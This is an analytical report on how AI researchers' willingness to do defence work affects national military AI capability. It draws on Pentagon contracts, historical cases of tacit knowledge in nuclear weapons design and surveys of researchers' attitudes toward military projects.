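# Researchers' willingness to do defence work and national AI capability

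## Who builds military AI, and whose consent does it need?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, flying an aircraft without a pilot, summarising intelligence reports or predicting when an engine will fail. The US military has paid for AI research since the 1960s and was for decades the field's main public funder. Private companies now train the most capable models, mostly for civilian customers. A defence ministry that wants those models needs the agreement of the companies and, less directly, of their employees. Some employees object to weapons work. Others are foreign citizens, live abroad or could not get security clearance.

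How much researchers' willingness to do defence work matters depends on what the armed forces need them for. The relevant measure is military AI capability, meaning what a state's armed forces can do with AI in practice, from the models available to them to the units trained to use those models. This capability depends on five layers of work, and a state can be strong in one and weak in another.

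### The layers, and who does the work

General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and interpret images, are at the bottom. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable of these models, do almost all the work at this level. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) signed agreements with four of them: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. Each deal was worth up to $200 million, and the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

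The list of suppliers has changed since then. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a War Department release of May 2026, lists eight. Google, OpenAI and xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX, appear again, joined by Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, the chip designer NVIDIA and a young firm called Reflection. Several of these mainly sell chips or computing power. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that Reflection had yet to release any model to the public, and complained that the department would not disclose the terms of the agreements. Anthropic is absent because it insisted on keeping its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and in September an appeals court let that label stand (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can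 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), although a judge in California had found a parallel action illegal.

A general-purpose model has been trained on little drone footage and has no link to a military database, so it has to be adapted. Some of this work is routine labour. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Army has spent more than $100 million since 2021 on data labelling by Scale AI, and that Enabled Intelligence has a contract worth up to $700 million to turn satellite and drone imagery into training data. Four cloud companies store the data under another contract with a ceiling of $9 billion. Other work requires skilled engineers inside the laboratories. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle (2026) that the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. Adaptation can also mean changing how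 a model behaves. Commercial models decline some requests, and *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates".

Defence companies do most of the integration, connecting models to weapons and command systems. Palantir, a data analysis company, makes the Maven Smart System, which gathers the military's data sources in one place and helps commanders choose targets. In 2025 the Army folded 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Anduril, which makes drones and surveillance towers, sells software called Lattice that lets its machines share data and track targets. Shield AI supplies software that pilots drones. Model developers can also be involved in integration. In a $100 million contest to direct drone swarms, a team led by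 the self-driving company Applied Intuition plans to use OpenAI's model to turn spoken orders into machine-readable instructions. The old arms makers are still far larger. Toh and Ayoub put Lockheed Martin's defence revenue at $76 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with $903 million for Palantir and $912 million for Anduril.

Testing falls mostly to the government, and the United States has recently cut its capacity to do it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational tests of major weapons, which is responsible for 268 systems. A 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Department's Silicon Valley outpost, had already found that the department lacked the people and tools to check contractors' AI against its own principles and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". One costly failure was the Army's contract with Microsoft, worth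 up to $22 billion, for augmented-reality headsets. Auditors later found that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing them. A congressman reported that most soldiers who tried the headset suffered at least one physical impairment. Anduril has since taken over the programme.

The last group is the troops. The department reported in May that 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Google's Gemini was the first model there, and that xAI's Grok and ChatGPT joined it on 31 August. But one official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with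 a paid Claude subscription at home did the work of four hours on government systems, and that on GenAI.mil "I can't build agents". This seems inconsistent with the department's figure for agents, though access may differ by user or the department may count generously. Either way, a count of users and prompts is weak evidence of what a unit can do.

Universities and government laboratories supply ideas and trained people to all five layers rather than forming one of their own. Some laboratories also act as buyers. The Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, invites outside researchers to propose work on automatic target recognition.

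### How the work moved out of the government's hands

In 1960 American defence research accounted for 36 per cent of the world's spending on research and development, according to Gallo's *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, a study for the US Congress. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in a 1999 history that most federal support for AI had come from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and other parts of the Department of Defense. They put the federal share of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering at roughly 70 per cent since 1976. In those years, defence money would often have helped pay for American computer scientists' salaries and large machines.

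Civilian markets then outgrew the military one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* dates the estrangement between the Pentagon and the technology industry from 1993, when the deputy defence secretary told contractors at a Pentagon dinner to expect deep and lasting cuts. Mergers reduced the arms industry to five giant companies, while the next generation of technology companies sold to consumers. Distrust grew with the Iraq war and with Edward Snowden's disclosure in 2013 that the government had broken into technology companies' systems to spy. By the time Defence Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford in 2015 to ask for a reconciliation, the department had lost bargaining power. It was used to being the only buyer of missiles and aircraft carriers, but one of its own procurement specialists said that in Silicon Valley it was "not even an important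 minority buyer".

Researchers' consent began to matter more when defence became a smaller customer. A customer that pays for a third of the world's research can set the agenda without consulting many people. When the customer is a minor one, firms have to decide whether the work is worth the trouble, and they have to consider the opinions of staff who could work on something else. Defence money has since recovered substantially. Venture investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, and nine AI firms that the Bulletin examined had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defence work in the last fiscal year. Silicon Valley's attitude to defence work in 2013 is therefore a poor guide to 2026.

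Companies and their employees now each give or withhold consent, and they can disagree. A company consents through its contract and terms of use, and its employees consent by staying and doing the work. In Anthropic's dispute with the department, the company refused and the department changed supplier. In September the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael is a party to the dispute, so his claim about users' preferences should be treated with some caution. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it. A ministry with several suppliers needs the consent of some frontier laboratories, but not of any particular one.

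### Four conditions for a usable researcher

Counting a country's AI experts overstates what its military can draw on. A skilled person is usable only if four conditions hold:

- **Present.** The person lives in the country, or an employer there can hire them from abroad.
- **Permitted.** The person has whatever visa, citizenship or security clearance (official permission to see classified information) the job demands.
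- **Willing.** The person accepts the job actually on offer, which may not match what the same person would tell a survey.
- **Retained.** The person stays. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, know-how that passes between people who work together and is hard to write down, so a departure can cost more than one salary's worth of work.

Suppose 1,000 people have the skill for a job and 80 per cent of them meet each of four further conditions, including willingness. If the conditions are independent, the usable pool is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 410 people, and raising willingness to 90 per cent would add about 50. In reality the conditions overlap. For example, a foreign-born engineer who cannot get a clearance may also be the one most likely to leave after the government prosecutes a colleague. Overlap makes the usable pool larger than the multiplication suggests, but removing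 one barrier then adds fewer people, because more of those it excluded still face another. In the extreme case, where the same 200 people fail all four conditions, 800 are usable and removing any one barrier adds nobody.

The conditions also apply at different stages of the work. Someone who trains a general-purpose model in San Francisco needs no clearance for the Army to use it later, but the engineer who installs it on a classified network does. Even a small cleared team can therefore make a large uncleared team's work available to the military, if the company agrees.

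### Three ways to take part

The need for consent is clearest when people build weapons. An engineer at Anduril who writes targeting software knows what it is for, and agreed to that by taking the job. If enough of these engineers refuse, the weapon is finished late or works less well.

Working for a company that sells to the military is more common among AI researchers, and it is a much less clear case. Maven now runs on ChatGPT, so a researcher who improves ChatGPT's reasoning also improves Maven, without anyone needing to ask them about targeting. The researcher would still be contributing after declining a military project inside the company, and could stop only by resigning or persuading the employer to stop selling to the military.

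Once research is published, a military can use it without the researcher's consent. It can read a paper or download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, without the researcher's knowledge. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) argue in *The implicated scientist* that the researcher is still involved. They borrow Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject" for someone who contributes to or benefits from a harmful system without controlling it. They say they don't mean the term as blame, and they urge researchers to avoid military money where possible and to act collectively. But the term covers nearly everyone in the field, so it gives individuals little help in deciding which job to turn down. The paper does acknowledge that a tenured professor has more room to act than a student on a visa.

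People move between these roles, and some hold two at once. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite Helsing, a German start-up that makes AI-guided attack drones. Its chief scientist used to help run Facebook's AI research laboratory, and its researchers have co-authored papers presented at the same conferences as those of academics who would never work there.

### Does "basic research" count?

Many academics who take defence money see their work as far removed from weapons because it is basic research, which aims at understanding with no particular use in view. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) tested that idea against the US Department of Defense's own calls for proposals. From 46,175 calls in a public US database, they kept only the department's PDF files, which left 7,187 documents issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They used software to search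 the collection, group successive editions of the same call and sort passages by topic, then read a selection closely.

They found that some calls for basic research openly state military aims. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a prize grant for university scientists, invites "blue sky" research and quotes a definition of basic research as work with no specific applications in mind. But it also requires the work to relate to "long-term national security needs" and lists training students "for the defense workforce" among its aims. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing, addressed to historically black colleges, mentions artillery targeting as a possible use. A Navy call covers both basic and applied work on AI and hardly separates them.

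The calls also changed as the science did. In 2017 and 2018 they described the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and several barred applicants from using it. By 2024 the fellowship call included AI in its sections on applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science. Widder and colleagues describe a recurring move they name "one small problem", in which a call praises a technique's success, notes that it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to close the gap. They call the whole relationship "mutual enlistment", because academics shape their proposals to what the military wants and the military takes up what academics find exciting. They argue that the category of basic research lets academics avoid thinking about where this leads.

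This is a persuasive reading of the documents, but it leaves a gap as evidence about researchers, because a funding call states what an agency hopes to fund. The study did not follow who won the grants, what they produced, or whether any of it reached a weapon, and it presents its findings as indicative. The sums are also small. Basic and applied research together receive less than a tenth of the department's research and development spending. Basic research gets about a third as much as applied, or less than 2.5 per cent of the total.

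Defenders of such grants can point to their civilian benefits. DARPA paid for foundations of computing and the internet and later supported self-driving cars. Apple's Siri came out of a 2002 military programme to streamline decisions, and Google's search builds on research funded for the intelligence agencies. The National Academies credit federal funding with advances in computer graphics and computer architecture as well as AI. University rules also keep much of the work open. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the department, requires by default that researchers be free to publish. Widder and colleagues question the distinctions universities draw. They note that Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists classed an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as non-weapons research because the university had not itself mounted weapons on it. One of the three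 thanks the military for partly funding his own work.

Both sides can be right, since the same grant can serve military and civilian purposes. But the more general and open the research is, the less the military needs the researcher's consent, because it can read the results like anyone else. A professor who refuses the grant avoids taking part but withholds little from the state, unless nobody else would have done the work. The line about training students may matter more for national capability. A laboratory that depends on defence money produces graduates who know the agencies and their problems, and some may later take the jobs that do require consent. Widder and colleagues did not trace where the students went.

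## When does losing researchers cost a state capability?

Losing a researcher reduces a state's capability when nobody else can do the job, or when the replacement does it later or worse. The size of the loss depends on who remains and how easily an employer can find others, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both.

### Counting usable researchers

For any given job, the four conditions combine into one formula:

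usable researchers = skilled people × share present × share permitted × share willing × share retained

Each share applies to the people who met the conditions before it. Analysts usually have figures only for the whole profession, and multiplying those gives an exact result only if the conditions are independent.

As an illustration, suppose 10,000 skilled people already live in the country and all stay in their jobs, so that the shares present and retained are both 1. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a small survey of American AI professionals, supplies the other two shares, which this example assumes are independent. Of those who gave their citizenship, 81 per cent were US citizens, and 42 per cent of those asked about a battlefield project were willing to work on it. If the job is open only to citizens,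 10,000 × 0.81 × 0.42 leaves about 3,400 people. For a disaster-relief project, which 86 per cent were willing to join, the same calculation leaves about 7,000. The 42 per cent rests on 19 answers, so neither result is an estimate of the real American workforce.

A ministry that wants 1,000 competent machine-learning engineers can find them in a pool of 3,400 and may hardly notice the 4,700 citizens who said no. But if only 50 people in the country can lead a particular task, the same percentages leave 17, too few for a ministry that wants to run 20 such projects at once. Luck also matters more in small groups. If five people have a skill, there is about a one in eight chance that none of them is both a citizen and willing to do battlefield work. For disaster relief, the chance is about one in 400.

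Refusals can also lower the average ability of the researchers a ministry hires, even when enough are willing. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and the ministry hires the best 1,000 people it can get. From all 10,000 it would take the top tenth, who on average stand about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. From the willing 3,400 it has to take the top 29 per cent, and the average drops to about 1.2. The real gap would be smaller, since a ministry can't outbid every technology company for the top tenth. The gap would matter little for labelling images but a good deal for inventing a new way to guide a drone without satellite signals.

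### From people to output

A programme that loses a fifth of its staff usually loses less than a fifth of its output, because the first people an employer hires take the most useful jobs and later ones share the same computers and data. Economists often represent this by raising the number of workers to a power below one. If output varies with the number of researchers to the power 0.5, and everything else stays fixed, losing 20 per cent of them reduces output by about 11 per cent, since 0.8^0.5 is about 0.89.

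The 0.5 is an assumption, and changing it changes the answer considerably. The right-hand column below shows the fall from 10,000 people to 3,400.

| Power | Output lost when 20% of researchers go | Output lost when 66% go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 66% |

A low power suits work limited mainly by compute or data, and AI tools that do part of the research may lower it further. A high power suits work that has plenty of machines but too few people to use them.

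Hiring replacements reduces the loss. If a laboratory of 100 loses 20 researchers and hires 20 newcomers who each do three quarters as much work as an established researcher in their first year, it has the equivalent of 95 people that year. If output grows with the square root of headcount, the loss of output falls from 11 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Where the newcomers come from matters to the state, though not to the laboratory. If they leave online advertising, the military gains without losing anything it cares about, but if they leave another defence programme, the shortage only moves to that programme.

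Employers can also pay more. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers each postdoctoral biologist received, since many had several at once. Firms that let their scientists publish offered on average 25 per cent less. The result depends on comparing offers to the same person, probably because the ablest scientists attract offers with both higher pay and more freedom, which hides the trade-off in a comparison between people. The figure implies that a firm that forbids publication, as a lot of secret defence work would require, must pay about a third more (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33).

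The scientists' dislike of giving up publication may be stronger than the 25 per cent suggests. The journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* separates two effects. Scientists accept lower wages to do open research, but open research also gives a firm early access to useful discoveries, and the firm may pass some of that gain to its staff as higher pay. If both effects are present, the 25 per cent is the first minus the second.

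This is thin evidence for military AI, because it comes from young biologists more than twenty years ago and a wish to publish differs from a moral objection. Someone might give up publishing for a third more pay and still refuse any sum to write targeting software. Higher pay recruits reluctant people but not those who would refuse at any salary. It is also expensive. If each 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 1 per cent more people, replacing a 20 per cent loss takes a 25 per cent rise. The employer normally has to give existing staff the rise too, so it pays a quarter more for the same work. A ministry that can afford this keeps its capability at a higher cost.

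### Know-how that leaves with people

Money helps least when a skill takes years to learn and nobody has written it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, found such a skill in nuclear weapons design, drawing on designers' recollections and the history of the bomb's spread. They argued that if the present designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented, because a later generation would have to repeat much of the original process. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

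MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* reports interviews with American nuclear weapon designers, who had computer programs of up to a million lines and access to the fastest machines in the world. One still said that the programs explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. Another had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because "It's too dynamic." A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, so an example with 50 people who can lead a task is plausible.

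The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this. An early plan for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos called for 43 people, including secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of the unforeseen work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, then gave the Soviets a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton's team took four years to copy the design, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Much of that time was spent building a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, but the team also had to repeat the calculations and experiments.

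Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a fairer comparison because it was in the same country. Its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written, but the two laboratories were on bad terms and seldom worked face to face. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, fizzled. The first was so weak that it left the bomb's tower standing. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

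Livermore's first bombs failed partly because its founders had deliberately chosen an untried design. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, report that Britain also took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to make it. By the dates in *Knowing Machines*, Britain needed about five years and the Soviet Union, with no such veterans, about four, so personal contact with the original team cannot have been decisive. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists other things a bomb programme needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and institutions able to run a huge construction project.

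MacKenzie also concedes that the first test of every country outside the United States seems to have worked, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only people trained by the previous team can succeed. He concedes too that some of the designers were resisting a ban on nuclear testing when they stressed how much depended on their own judgement. Their claim holds best for compact modern warheads, where small errors can ruin the explosion, because simpler and heavier bombs tolerate larger errors. On this evidence, losing experienced people delayed a state by years on the most demanding designs but did not stop a determined state with money from building a basic weapon.

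The loss is probably even smaller in AI, for two reasons. First, engineers can rerun most failed experiments within days, although few organisations can afford to repeat the largest training runs. A nuclear test was expensive and politically awkward, and it destroyed the instruments nearest to it. Second, anyone with a trained model's parameters and enough computing power has the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still had to make the bomb after Fuchs handed over a drawing. A military that already has a model on its servers therefore keeps it when the people who trained it resign, and needs tacit knowledge mostly to make the next model or fit the present one to a particular weapon.

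### A few experts or many engineers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks governments worry too much about elite researchers. According to Wellisz's summary in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, across many industries than by dominating a few leading sectors. In remarks published by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Ding concluded that a country that wants this spread should widen its pool of ordinary engineers before it deepens its pool of top experts. In Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he said that for AI this means routes such as community colleges and skill certificates, which he thought the United States was better placed than China to provide.

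In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) extended the argument to armed forces. They proposed that a general-purpose technology favours militaries backed by a strong civilian industry, because the technology slightly improves hundreds of military tasks and each improvement needs people who understand it. They tested this on electricity before and during the First World War.

Russia had some excellent specialists. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, Japan sent a delegation to learn from its mine school in 1877, and its forces jammed Japanese radio in 1904. The army paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful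 of Morse machines. The Germans read Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Britain, which had a far stronger electrical industry, broke German ciphers and tracked German ships by their radio traffic.

Russia was also poorer than Britain and may have had a worse army. To separate these explanations, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a narrower technology of the same period. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, including two classes as good as any abroad, and they fought effectively in the Black Sea. General backwardness should have held back the submarines too, but Russia had the fairly small group of people with the particular skills needed to design and run them.

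The comparison is clever but rests on one technology and two countries, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case generalises poorly. The contrast is also imperfect, since Russia depended on Germany for its submarines' engines. If the comparison is right, the effect of losing researchers depends on the kind of military AI. Software that sorts maintenance records, drafts reports and plans supply convoys resembles electricity, and a state can staff that work from a very large pool. An autopilot that must fly through jamming on a tiny chip resembles the submarine, so the refusal of a few specialists could weaken a state's capability.

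In Ding and Dafoe's account, willingness matters even for the electricity-like work, because the advantage goes to militaries that can draw on civilian industry. A military cannot draw on people who won't work with it. The US Navy had this problem in the 1890s, though its electricians left for better jobs, not for reasons of conscience. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and inventor, complained that most of its trained electricians had gone into civilian work and that "so far as helping the Navy goes, their services are lost." The loss was not permanent, since a vice-president of General Electric raised a volunteer corps of 1,000 electricians and engineers in the 1898 war with Spain. A broad civilian profession can serve as a reserve if its members would volunteer in a war they had not expected, but their peacetime attitudes can't establish whether they would.

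Losing researchers also matters more if AI changes warfare quickly. Ding and Dafoe expect AI's main military effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and institutions cause the delay at least as much as a lack of experts does. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to absorb it, partly because captains disliked taking orders from shore. AI is already spreading faster than that, at least by the Pentagon's count of people who have tried its AI portal. In a race lasting months, a state has no time to expand its engineering schools, so the experts it has at the start matter more than Ding's history implies.

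### Models built by somebody else

A state short of researchers can also use other people's work. Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, two political scientists whom Ding and Dafoe argue against, expected commercial technology to spread quickly to weaker militaries and narrow their gap with the leaders. Open-weight models are the most direct way this could happen.

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers from three institutions, including two under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a system meant to gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports that the team took an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT beat some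 models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this.

Meta's terms banned military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce the ban. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that once a company has released an open model, others can modify it for purposes the company never intended. So even a Meta researcher who would never have worked for the Chinese military contributed to ChatBIT.

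ChatBIT is weak evidence of capability. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm what it could do, and the paper did not say whether any unit used it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used to train most models, and doubted they had added much. Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, but her objection is sound. Further training on a small set of documents can teach a model military vocabulary and the form of a staff answer without making it much better at judging a battlefield.

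Borrowing also has limits. The borrower gets only what a foreign company chooses to publish, when it chooses to, and can lose access to later versions if the company stops releasing them. The downloaded model is only the base, and the state still needs usable researchers of its own to do the rest of the work. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, described using Llama 2, a language model from California, to train strategies for jamming from aircraft, which required knowledge of airborne jamming from their own side.

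## How many AI researchers refuse defence work, and which work do they refuse?

Researchers' willingness to do defence work depends on the type of work. In surveys from 2019 to 2026, between an eighth and a quarter of respondents objected to all military work. Well over half objected to lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, while very few objected to logistics.

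The percentages are hard to compare because the surveys asked different questions. One team asked researchers whether they approved of other people's military work. Another asked engineers how comfortable they felt with various uses of AI, and another described a hypothetical contract and asked whether respondents would work on it. A study of students compared their answers with where they had applied for jobs.

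The three most detailed surveys date from between autumn 2019 and spring 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the release of ChatGPT and most of the recent investment in defence start-ups. All three found much the same order of jobs, from least to most objectionable, and that order has probably lasted. The percentages may have changed a lot since then, in either direction.

### Which work people object to

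Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the survey used in the previous section's worked example. Aiken and colleagues searched LinkedIn for people who listed a skill such as machine learning or computer vision and worked at AI-heavy companies in six American metropolitan areas. They emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, and 160 (4 per cent) responded. Of the 140 who said how they generally felt about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent neutral and just under a quarter negative.

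Whether a majority would take the job depends on the neutral group. The share willing is nearly eight in ten if all of them would take it and fewer than four in ten if none would.

An experiment inside the survey gives a better idea of what the neutral people might do. Each respondent read about one of five hypothetical contracts that their employer was considering bidding for. Two were for predicting extreme weather for disaster relief and two were for augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective, with an American and an allied version of each. The fifth was for the department's back-office operations. As already noted, 86 per cent were willing to work on American disaster relief and 42 per cent on the American headsets. For allied disaster relief the share was 81 per cent. Across all five groups it was 64 per cent, which implies about 55 per cent for the back-office and allied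 headset groups combined.

Each group had only 19 to 27 people, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 42 per cent figure runs from about 23 to 64 per cent. The interval for American disaster relief runs from about 65 to 95 per cent. The gap between relief work and battlefield work is probably real, but it could be small or very large.

Aiken and colleagues concluded that their findings call into question the claim that the industry is unwilling to work with the military. That seems right for weather prediction but is less clear for weapons. The battlefield contract in the experiment was for a headset, much like those Microsoft tried to make for the Army, and participants did not have to consider software that picks targets.

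In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They received 524 answers, a response rate of 17 per cent, and about four in five respondents worked in universities. Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on them, compared with 6 per cent for military logistics.

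Researchers can disapprove of other people's work without giving anything up, so the survey's question about what they would do themselves is more useful. Respondents who opposed a kind of work chose from a list of actions they might take if their own organisation took it up. For lethal autonomous weapons, 31 per cent of everyone who got the weapons question chose "resign or threaten to resign", though only opponents saw the list. Since at least 58 per cent were opponents, at most about 53 per cent of opponents chose it (31 ÷ 58). The option also combines threatening to resign with resigning, so someone who would threaten to leave and then accept a transfer counts the same as someone who would leave.

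Resignation was much rarer in the CSET survey, where the contracts were milder. The most common responses to an employer's bid were to express interest in joining the project (36 per cent), do nothing (24 per cent) and avoid working on it (20 per cent). Resigning, threatening to resign, protesting in public and speaking out publicly were the least popular choices. An engineer who avoids a project does the company little harm if enough colleagues will take it on, but when an engineer resigns the company also loses their civilian work.

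Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND, a non-profit research institute, surveyed a broader group of 1,178 software engineers drawn from defence contractors, large Silicon Valley companies and the alumni of leading computer science departments. About a third of respondents at three large software companies felt uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov (2022), a news site on government business. Pacifism explains little of this discomfort, since nearly 90 per cent of participants thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression. More than three quarters of each group saw Russia and China as serious threats.

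CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, a short comparison of the two surveys, gives more detail on RAND's respondents. They were less comfortable with a use of AI the more lethal or destructive it was, the weaker the human oversight, and the further the people in control were from the battlefield. Lethal force without human supervision made 71 per cent uncomfortable. But respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with AI that audits accounts, plans supplies, helps after natural disasters or uses force to intercept unmanned weapons. Destroying a drone is violent and often leaves little time for human judgement, so their objection was to killing people, especially with no human in charge.

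A newer and far larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covers the subject only in passing. In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 researchers around the world who had published AI papers. They had a response rate of 7.6 per cent and analysed 4,260 answers. Asked how governments should change their AI funding, respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. The paper reports nothing about whether respondents would do defence work themselves, and a researcher can think the army has enough money and still accept a job there.

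The same survey invited people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 replies into categories that include misinformation, jobs and bias, but none specifically for weapons. Some worry about weapons probably falls under "malicious use", the largest category at 10.6 per cent, where one sample answer mentions armed forces. Even so, military AI does not seem to have been a leading concern for most researchers in 2024. People with no settled view may be easier for an employer to recruit, but their opinions may also change quickly once a particular contract makes the news.

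### Reasons for saying yes and no

Aiken and colleagues asked people to write down the most convincing reason for working on a military AI contract and the most convincing reason against. About 65 per cent of the reasons in favour concerned doing good, most often for the country, and 40 per cent concerned research opportunities and funding. When the same people chose from a list, they picked interesting problems most often and access to unique resources second, while just under half picked civic duty. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the list left out some ways of doing good, or that people think of good causes first but find the practical attractions more compelling once they are mentioned. People may also prefer to volunteer a noble reason.

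On the other side, 59 per cent wrote about causing harm. Some opposed taking part in anything that kills, while others objected only to offensive uses, mass surveillance or a lack of safety checks. The next most common group of reasons was practical rather than ethical, covering limits on publishing, bureaucracy and loss of control over the project, and one respondent cited only lower pay.

Researchers with a negative view of military work overwhelmingly cited discomfort with how the department would use the results, and only one of the 17 (6 per cent) was put off by clearance rules. Those with a positive view more often complained about clearances and under-resourced projects. Cutting a ministry's paperwork would therefore mostly please people who already liked the idea of working for it. That could still be worthwhile, since willing people also leave, but it would change few objectors'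 minds.

The same split appears in the answers about what would make people more willing. Both camps most often chose the ability to provide a global benefit such as humanitarian relief, and a majority of all 133 respondents chose funding for basic research only. Around 40 per cent chose defensive applications or stronger commitments on safety and privacy. Then the camps parted:

| What would increase willingness | Already positive (53 people) | Already negative (33 people) |
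|---|---|---|
| A greater threat from foreign adversaries | 40% | 9% |
| Administrative or other non-combat work | 25% | 45% |

These answers bear on whether a broad civilian profession would volunteer in a crisis, as American electricians did in 1898. They suggest that a foreign threat would mainly make people who already favour defence work keener, and few objectors expected it to change their minds. But the respondents were safe in 2020 and only imagining a threat, and people do not always predict accurately how they would behave in a war.

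Official promises had a modest effect. The Department of Defense had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, weeks before the survey began, but 67 per cent of respondents knew nothing about them. After receiving a link to the text, more than half said it made no difference, and nearly all the others said they were now more willing. Low trust in the military may limit the effect of such documents. Only a minority of respondents trusted the American military to develop AI in the public interest, whereas more than 75 per cent trusted universities and their own employers. RAND also found low trust, but the engineers it studied had little confidence in leaders in general, including their own, according to a reprint of its findings in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a page from Argentina's national defence university.

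People who had worked on Defense Department projects, or knew more about the department, viewed it more positively. Familiarity may win people over, in which case placements and small contracts would increase the number of people willing to do defence work. Or people who like the military may seek out military projects. Aiken and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

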